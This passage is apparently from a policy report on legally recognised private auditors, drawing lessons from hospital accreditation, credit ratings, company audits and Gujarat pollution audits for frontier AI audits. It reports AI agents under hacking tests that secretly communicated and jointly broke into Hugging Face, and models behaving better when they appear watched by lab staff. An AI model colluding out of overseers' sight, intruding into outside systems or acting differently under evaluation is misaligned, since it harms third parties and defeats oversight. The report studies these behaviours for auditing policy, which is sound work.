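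The federal label was therefore not necessary for organic food to grow. The slower growth afterwards doesn't show that the label held the market back, since a small market can grow faster in percentage terms. The Packer's *USDA report examines organic's growth over 20 years* reports that certified land continued to expand. Without the law, strict private certifiers might have prospered along with the market, or larger food companies might have created a lax certificate of their own and outsold them.

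For biofuels, the answer depends on whether the law is compared with having no sustainability criteria or with having no renewable energy target. If the EU had required fuel suppliers to use biofuel without setting sustainability criteria, the British figures suggest that most of the fuel would have gone uncertified. The 2009 criteria look like a large improvement on that. But the same directive required member states to get 10% of their transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. When the directive was adopted, biofuel supplied about 4% of transport fuel, so meeting the target with crops would have multiplied demand for them by about two and a half.

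Certification can't do much about the effects of that extra demand. An auditor can confirm that a rapeseed field was not recently a forest, but can't detect whether the field used to grow food and somebody on another continent cleared a forest to grow that food instead. Friends of the Earth and other campaigners called certification a "smokescreen" for this reason. If they are right, stricter farm criteria would not have fixed the policy, and the certificates may have done harm by making a larger biofuel market politically acceptable. The EU's later limits on crop-based fuel suggest that it came to accept at least part of this argument.

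Critics also tend to compare a law with the best private standard, such as that of the most demanding organic certifier or RSB. This is the right comparison if the best standard was about to spread. I found little evidence of this in British biofuels, where suppliers had two years to choose a good scheme and mostly chose none. The comparison is easier to justify for organic food, where shoppers were already paying extra and USDA deliberately stopped certifiers from certifying to stricter standards under their own seals.

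Those shoppers probably explain much of the difference between the two cases. A company that sells organic milk needs its customers to trust the label, so parts of the industry pressed USDA for clearer rules and better enforcement. Drivers usually don't know which scheme certified the biofuel in their tank. The supplier needs a certificate to satisfy the government, and the government accepts any recognised certificate. An AI developer buying a compulsory audit in Illinois is in this respect more like the biofuel supplier, while one that volunteers for an audit in California to reassure its customers is more like the organic milk company.

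## Whether legally recognised auditors stay strict: hospitals, credit ratings, company accounts and factory pollution

The evidence from biofuels gave some support to the fear that auditors become careless once the law guarantees them customers. Hospitals, credit ratings, company accounts and factory pollution offer a longer record. In all four fields, the law has required or rewarded a private auditor's approval, and the audited party has usually chosen and paid the auditor. The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The evidence from the other three fields is weaker but covers much longer periods and richer industries.

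### Hospitals

When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in 1965, it needed a quick way to decide which hospitals were fit to receive payments. The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit founded by medical and hospital associations in 1951, was already inspecting hospitals. Congress named it in the statute, so any hospital the Commission accredited automatically met almost all of Medicare's conditions. The Act also barred officials from requiring more than the Commission did, until Congress removed that limit in 1972.

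The Commission then raised its criteria. Its old standards had described the minimum that a hospital needed, and Medicare's conditions largely copied them. A private certificate for meeting the same minimum would have added little, so the Commission rewrote its standards to describe an "optimal achievable" level of care and published the new version in 1970. One would not have expected this from the bargaining argument. The Commission could do it because deemed status left it in charge of its own criteria, whereas American organic certifiers lost the right to require more.

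The Commission's inspections were less impressive. *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared them with inspections by state officials. By then the Commission accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, and those hospitals received about $98 billion a year for treating Medicare inpatients. The Commission normally made one announced visit to each hospital every three years. State inspectors visited a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's visit. The report examined 500 of these pairs of inspections from 2000 to 2002 and counted serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet one of Medicare's 23 conditions.

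| | Found by state inspectors | Missed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a serious deficiency | 157 | 123 (78%) |
| All serious deficiencies | 241 | 167 (69%) |
| Deficiencies in buildings and fire safety | 107 | 87 (81%) |
| Deficiencies in patient care | 134 | 80 (60%) |

At one hospital in Alabama, the Commission's inspectors missed exits without emergency lighting and a fire alarm system that nobody had inspected that year. The Commission may have done worst on fire safety because it relied partly on the hospital's own assessment, whereas state officials generally inspected fire safety separately.

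The Commission called the report misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was that state inspectors had found the hospitals in compliance with 98% of Medicare's requirements. The figure is right, since the state inspectors made about 11,000 checks and found 241 failures. But it doesn't show how many of those failures the Commission's inspectors had caught, and it would be the same if they had missed all 241.

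A better objection is that the state inspectors were not very reliable either. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of the hospitals they visited, compared with fewer than 10% in Florida and New York and none in Louisiana. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states. GAO also counted only deficiencies that the states found and the Commission missed, not the reverse. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, although federal officials tried to exclude those and gave the Commission a chance to dispute individual findings.

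GAO's comparison therefore shows that the Commission missed many problems, but not that legal recognition was the reason. Showing that would require comparing these inspections with the Commission's inspections before 1965, or with those of an accreditor whose approval had no legal value. The weakness wasn't new, as GAO (1979) had already reported that the Commission and the states used different inspection methods and standards.

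The law made it hard to correct the Commission. Medicare officials could put other accreditors on probation or withdraw their recognition, but only Congress could do so for the Commission's hospital programme. The officials had also cut their check inspections from 5% of accredited hospitals to about 1%.

Even the measure used to judge accreditors was flawed. It was the number of hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency but the accreditor found no comparable one, divided by the number of hospitals in the sample. A result of 20% or more would trigger a review of an ordinary accreditor. In GAO's figures for the Commission, the state found serious deficiencies at 157 of 500 hospitals and the Commission found comparable ones at 34 of those, which gives (157 − 34) ÷ 500, or about 25%. But if only 15% of hospitals had had a serious deficiency, an accreditor that missed them all would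 have scored 15% and passed. Dividing by the number of deficient hospitals would have avoided this problem.

Congress ended the Commission's privilege in 2008, and from 2010 the Commission needed approval from Medicare officials, like any other accreditor. It had also started unannounced visits in 2006. Either change could have improved its inspections, but nobody seems to have repeated GAO's comparison in a way that would separate their effects. Consequences for hospitals remained light. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014, and that the Commission withdrew accreditation from fewer than 1% of hospitals out of compliance that year.

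Studies of patients are a little more favourable to private accreditors. Lam and colleagues (2018, BMJ) compared about 3,300 privately accredited US hospitals with about 1,060 that state officials inspected instead. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, so the small difference may have nothing to do with accreditation, but the study found no sign that patients fared worse at privately inspected hospitals.

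The physician and economist Anupam Jena and two colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission visit with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. About 7.0% of the first group died within 30 days, against 7.2% of the second. Patients don't choose a hospital because inspectors are there, so the visits probably caused the difference, perhaps because staff were more careful. If hospitals improve only while inspectors are there, they get less out of accreditation than they could.

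### Credit ratings

American regulators began using credit ratings in the 1930s and relied on them much more after 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few recognised agencies. Partnoy's theory that ratings became licences is hard to test, because a rating usually provides both information and a legal advantage.

In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, DBRS, which had been publishing ratings for years. Recognition gave DBRS no new information about the companies it rated, but its ratings now counted under the rules, so the effect of recognition could be separated from the effect of information. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010) found that bond yields then moved in the direction implied by DBRS's ratings. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's cost of borrowing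 fell by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. So recognition itself makes a favourable rating valuable, as Partnoy argued. The study doesn't show that DBRS became more lenient to take advantage of this.

The evidence on leniency is mostly about who pays. Until the early 1970s, investors bought ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P's increases were concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, as one would expect if the fee was influencing the rating. This is good evidence about the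 effect of one agency's change of payment model, which came a year before the SEC's 1975 rule.

In the years before 2008, the rating agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities backed by home loans. Congress's commission on the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades alone don't prove the agencies were favouring clients, because they also made honest errors in forecasting house prices.

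Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure contributed to inflated credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency where a business-oriented team issued ratings and a separate team monitored them afterwards. The monitors assessed complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Both findings are correlations, but a general failure to foresee the crash would not easily explain them.

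The agencies' ownership may also have mattered. Barnett observes that virtually all the leading certifiers in finance gave up partnership and other profit-limiting forms in the years before the crisis, but he doesn't think this timing justifies requiring certifiers to be nonprofits. Nonprofits can also want to keep their clients happy. The Joint Commission was a nonprofit throughout, and it still missed most of the deficiencies in GAO's sample. According to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), it also had a nonprofit affiliate that gave hospitals technical advice.

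Reformers tried two remedies. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer that disliked a preliminary rating could no longer go elsewhere without paying. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, much as Partnoy had proposed a decade earlier. Bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas and other measures of risk.

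The Dodd-Frank Act is in principle the best available test of what happens when a government withdraws legal recognition from private auditors, but it also exposed credit rating agencies to more lawsuits and to annual SEC examinations. Removing ratings from the rules took years, and many private contracts continued to refer to them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no sign that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the Act. The agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades, probably because the agencies were protecting themselves. An AI auditor who fears punishment for missing a danger, but not for raising false alarms, could respond in the same way.

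### Company accounts

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. Firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another's work, and the profession wrote the auditing standards. The energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop a large accounting fraud. The telecommunications company WorldCom then collapsed in 2002 after inflating its earnings by $11 billion.

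The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors of listed companies, writes auditing standards for them, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors check the files from some of a firm's audits to see whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion.

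Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of directors now does this instead of the managers. The Act also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it declined. The accounting case therefore gives some idea of what public inspection can achieve when clients keep most of their power to hire and pay auditors.

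DeFond and Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, count more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients that left the market. Those that left were worse on average than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the Oversight Board's rules, and their reviews and inspections were more critical. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year.

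This counts against the view that legal requirements protect lenient auditors, since the new rules seem to have driven many of them out. But the Act changed several things at once, and the cost of complying alone might have made small firms leave. Going concern opinions are also only a rough sign of quality, because an overcautious auditor may issue too many. DeFond and Lennox think their results suggest that inspections improved audits.

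Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) came closer to isolating the effect of inspection. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the Oversight Board, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the Board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection issued more going concern opinions and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how well their own regulators work, so this evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter is suggestive but not conclusive.

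Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that companies' share prices reacted more strongly to unexpectedly high or low profits once public oversight of their auditors began, as they should if investors trust the accounts more. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so a general change in the stock market is unlikely to explain the result. The share price reaction measures investors' trust, though, and investors could in theory trust inspected auditors more than those auditors deserve.

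Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, a trade publication's summary, also says that research overall suggests inspections improved audit quality. But after two decades of inspections, shallow auditing is still not rare. In 2023, the Oversight Board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones.

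### Factory pollution in Gujarat

In the mid-1990s, farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state was letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. In 1996, the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. A factory that doesn't submit a report risks being closed and losing its water and electricity.

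To keep auditors honest, the court had required them to get a new certificate every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. The board could also disqualify an auditor for false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anybody checked the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while honest measurement at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently saving money by not taking the measurements.

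Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed about half of them in the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
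3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took surprise measurements at factories in the old system. For suspended particles, a common form of air pollution, the ordinary auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

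| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row compares auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the cluster of particle readings under the limit shows that some remained.

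Some audit firms worked in both systems during the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors volunteering for the new system. A firm's honesty evidently depended a great deal on who chose, paid and checked it.

Factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system, which *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network J-PAL, converts to a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small and uncertain to count as an effect. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also made the overall fall look larger. When Duflo and colleagues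 capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limit afterwards. Accurate audits made factories cleaner only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it was most likely to act against the dirtiest. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit.

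The trial can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor for a good report if nobody repeated the measurements. Rechecks would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money and continue inventing numbers.

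Two patterns in the data hint that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks may each have made audits more accurate. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate at factories in the old system too, apparently because they realised that someone might check there as well. Neither pattern comes from random assignment, so other explanations are possible.

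The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also say two years may be too short to see whether auditors and recheckers eventually collude.

The trial should be cited with caution, because Gujarat had introduced only part of the reform by 2019. The pollution board approved the reform in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and did not introduce it until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the evaluation, reports that independent rechecks on site had not begun by 2019. Officials were examining the auditors' reports themselves instead. Officials did not explain the omission,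 and 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may be the reason.

Gujarat had therefore adopted the parts that remove the factory's control over the auditor, but left out the rechecks that would reveal whether auditors were telling the truth. Without rechecks, it is also hard to know whether the partial reform works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied versions of the scheme but kept letting factories certify themselves.

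India's national government took a similar step on 29 August 2025, when it issued rules for a new profession of environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules require random assignment and bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits by regulators, both of which were also part of the Gujarat trial.

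### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

None of the four cases shows directly that legal recognition makes auditors lax. DBRS's recognition comes closest, but it shows only that a recognised rating is worth more. In Gujarat, audits were compulsory and penalties were severe on paper, yet auditors routinely made up results when factories chose and paid them and nobody checked their work. The same auditors became much more accurate under different rules, although the audits were still compulsory. Legal recognition seems compatible with strict auditing if the law also deals with who hires auditors and who checks their work.

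The evidence for particular safeguards varies a lot:

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed pay from a pool, rechecks and accuracy bonuses together | Gujarat trial | Causal for the package, unknown for each part |
| Public inspection of auditors | Staggered start of oversight for company accounts, and countries that barred inspectors | Fairly strong, but without a randomised trial |
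| Payment by users instead of the audited company | S&P's switch in 1974 | Fairly strong for one agency |
| Unannounced visits | Hospital deaths during inspection weeks | Good evidence of a brief effect |
| Nonprofit or partnership form | Which certifiers failed | Correlation, with the Joint Commission as a counterexample |
| Government power to withdraw an auditor's recognition | Joint Commission after 2008 | No clean test |
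| Removing legal recognition | Dodd-Frank Act | No clean test |

Many audit laws prohibit conflicts of interest and let the government remove bad auditors, but these common safeguards are among the least tested. Gujarat's old system limited repeat audits and threatened dishonest auditors with disqualification. Neither rule did much when the board lacked reliable information about which auditors were dishonest. A power to punish auditors is probably necessary, but regulators also need evidence from something like the colleges' rechecks to use it.

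### Why a market with few clients is different

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, during the trial, between 34 and 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps a handful of qualified auditors. This makes the conflict of interest worse, because an auditor with two developers loses half its work if one leaves, while an audit team with 15 factories loses about 7%. So there is more to gain from having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor.

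Random assignment also works less well when there are few auditors. With three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor again next year, and each auditor can expect to audit every developer before long. An auditor might go easy on a company that could later hire it for voluntary work. A rule against selling other services to developers would help, but it could also drive away auditors who need that income.

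Auditing an AI developer takes longer to learn than measuring the smoke from a boiler. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to put work into understanding a client, as with company accounts. With a three-year term, a new auditor would not have to learn the developer's security systems every year, but the auditor and developer would also have more time to become friendly.

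Rechecks of AI audits also need a different design. In Gujarat, a team with 15 factories made 45 visits a year, so at a 20% recheck rate the colleges could be expected to repeat about nine of them. If an auditor falsified 29% of its results and each recheck tested one result, nine rechecks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.71⁹) of exposing at least one falsehood. At the same rate, an AI auditor that completes two audits a year would be rechecked only once every two and a half years on average. The obvious answer is to recheck part of every audit, which is affordable when there are so few.

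It is less obvious what the rechecker would measure. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. A second AI auditor can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or try again to reach the model weights without permission. But if two auditors disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, there is no true reading to check them against. A bonus for accuracy would then reward auditors for agreeing with the rechecker. Public inspectors of company accounts avoid part of this problem by asking whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and a government could inspect AI audits the same way.

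Whoever rechecks the audits must also be independent. Gujarat used engineering colleges that had long experience of measuring pollution and could not compete to audit the same factories. In AI, many people with the right skills work for developers, for rival auditors, or for organisations that need the developers' permission to study their models. A government testing body could do the rechecks if it had enough staff and its own legal right of access.

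A small market does have an advantage, because the public can watch five auditors more easily than 500 and a famous auditor has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can improve auditors' incentives even when clients hire them, but say recent American history suggests it isn't enough without public oversight. The rating agencies were few, famous and closely watched by investors, and this didn't keep them strict. Losing poor auditors could also do more harm in AI than in accounting, where clients found replacements after more than 600 small firms left.

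## Whether AI audit standards are ready for law and can be kept current

AI auditors have no legal limits to check against for most of what they examine, unlike the auditors who inspected factories in Gujarat. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators.

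A legislature could still borrow some existing material. Researchers have proposed levels of rigour for frontier audits, ISO has published standards for managing AI and for certifying the companies that do so, and evaluators have written rules about their own independence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine national governments and the European Union, has published guidance for third-party evaluators. But most of these documents are new, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

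### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for frontier developers. The paper has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including models that only their own staff use. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Several of the authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Transluce and UL Solutions.

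The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level sees more of the company and takes less of what it says on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor should detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
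| AAL-2, moderate | Months; part of the inner workings of key systems, logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; a company's selective use of favourable test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
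| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for hacking ability before release. An AAL-1 auditor would read the procedure and run some tests on one system. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, look through the release records for skipped steps, and confirm that customers are using the model the developer tested. An AAL-3 auditor would follow release decisions as the company made them. An AAL-4 auditor would consider whether the company was hiding a second, more dangerous model.

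Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. A law requiring AAL-3 now would therefore call for an audit that perhaps nobody can perform.

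The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Of the four counts of stringency, the levels describe the depth of checking but don't set the criteria. A legislature could therefore require AAL-2 audits of every large developer without limiting the risks that any of them takes.

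### Following a policy and having a good one

Auditors can check whether a developer follows its own policy more easily than they can judge whether the policy is good enough. For example, a developer might promise to delay any model that helps beginners complete a dangerous biology task more than 30% of the time. An auditor could repeat the test, get 25% and confirm that the developer kept its promise. But the right limit might be 10%, or the task might be much easier than making a real weapon.

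Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice. Where there is little regulation, an auditor could tell that a policy is too weak only by comparing it with best practice, which in a young industry is roughly whatever the most careful developers do. That comparison could show that one developer is worse than its rivals, but not that all of them are taking too much risk.

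The paper also proposes letting auditors choose their own tests and criteria instead of using the company's. This would make the audit harder to game, but it would create the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe unless the law specified, at least roughly, how much risk is acceptable.

Somebody also has to decide which harms the auditor examines. CDT sets out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment and is concerned that a badly designed system would examine the wrong harms. An auditor could do excellent AAL-2 work on biological weapons without examining discrimination at all. Even when an audit covers the right harms, CDT points out, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings.

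The tests are still unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a result means much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test several AI systems working together than when they test a model alone. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they imply that an auditor may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

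### What the ISO standards check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is further along than the AVERI levels because companies can already get certificates for it. It applies the "plan-do-check-act" approach of ISO 14001 to the risks of a company's AI systems, including their effects on people. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave some out if it explains why.

Any organisation that makes or uses AI can apply, so a bank with a customer service chatbot and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. Like ISO 14001, the standard does not set a level of performance. The developer in the biology example could pass with a limit of either 30% or 60%, as long as it had a proper process for choosing and reviewing the number.

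ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to ISO's general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general rules, a certificate lasts three years with at least one visit a year in between, and a certifier may not also advise a client on its management system. The client still normally chooses and pays the certifier. Together the two standards give legislatures a ready-made certificate and a way to approve the auditors who issue it, but neither sets a level of safety.

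Accountants and insurers are trying to add more technical testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American Institute of CPAs (a professional body for accountants) and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that requires new tests every quarter. Desai has an interest in such products because she runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate. But she warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

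One purpose of outside assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, is to give a developer extra expertise or staff for its own testing. Such help can be valuable, but it isn't meant to verify anything, and a law that accepted any work by an outside evaluator would let a developer count it as an audit.

### Rules on independence

A law that adopts a private standard for evaluator independence may also adopt the standard's gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for a developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose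 ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and that it lets donors to evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic writing on his own blog. Some of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, a law could make auditors wait before taking a job with a developer, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. His complaint that evaluators depend on developers for future access is harder to answer, and evaluators themselves have described this pressure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies carry out themselves or commission from vendors they choose.

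### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 illustrates this dependence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that agents which were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate and organised the attack together.

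The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned only two but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

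METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth during the inquiry. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. An incident investigation differs from a routine audit, but computing could clearly be a large expense for an auditor who has to read thousands of transcripts. METR (2026) also mentions other free credits, worth about $600,000, that a model developer had granted it.

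OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could cover, and left its own investigation and planned remedies out of scope. It could redact non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and says this influenced its judgement when it negotiated edits and redactions, but it stands by its substantive findings.

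A ban on fees would not have changed any of this, because METR didn't charge one. It depended on the company for permission, data and computing. A law could reduce that dependence by requiring every developer to give its auditor enough computing on standard terms, or a common fund could pay for the computing. The developer would still supply the data, so an auditor would need a legal right to ask for more and to report publicly if the developer refused.

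Within weeks of the attack, the inquiry had produced more public information than OpenAI was required to provide. A law should not be so rigid that outsiders could no longer work this quickly. But the inquiry relied on the company's cooperation, and its method may not work in a compulsory audit, which also has to cover companies that don't cooperate.

### Naming one edition: California's hens

If a legislature finds a standard worth adopting, it has to decide what happens when the standard changes. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, uses a static reference. It bans the sale of eggs from hens kept in cages or in too little space, wherever the farm is. Since 2022, each hen must have at least the floor space set in the 2017 edition of the cage-free guidelines by United Egg Producers, an industry association. That minimum is 1 square foot in a multi-tier building and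 1.5 square feet in one with a single level of litter.

The association's guidelines for caged hens allowed as little as 67 square inches per bird, less than half a square foot. Proposition 12 therefore made a fairly demanding voluntary option compulsory for everyone who sells eggs in California. At the start, the criteria were not weakened and their coverage was not narrowed. Some animal welfare campaigners still opposed the measure as too weak, because they wanted more than the industry's own voluntary standard.

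The criteria have since stayed fixed. If United Egg Producers decides that hens need twice as much space, California's requirement won't change until somebody amends the law, and legislators have less freedom to amend a measure passed by voters than one they passed themselves. An advantage of citing a single edition is that the association can't lower the legal minimum by publishing weaker guidelines, which matters when the author of a standard represents the companies that have to follow it.

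Hens will need about as much space in 2030 as they did in 2017, but an AI test may stop being useful much sooner, because models can come to pass it easily or developers can train them on similar questions. A law that named one edition of a hacking test could soon require developers to pass a test that no longer provided useful information. A static reference is better suited to duties that change slowly, such as keeping incident records or separating the people who approve a release from those who profit from it.

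### Following later editions: Pennsylvania's injured workers

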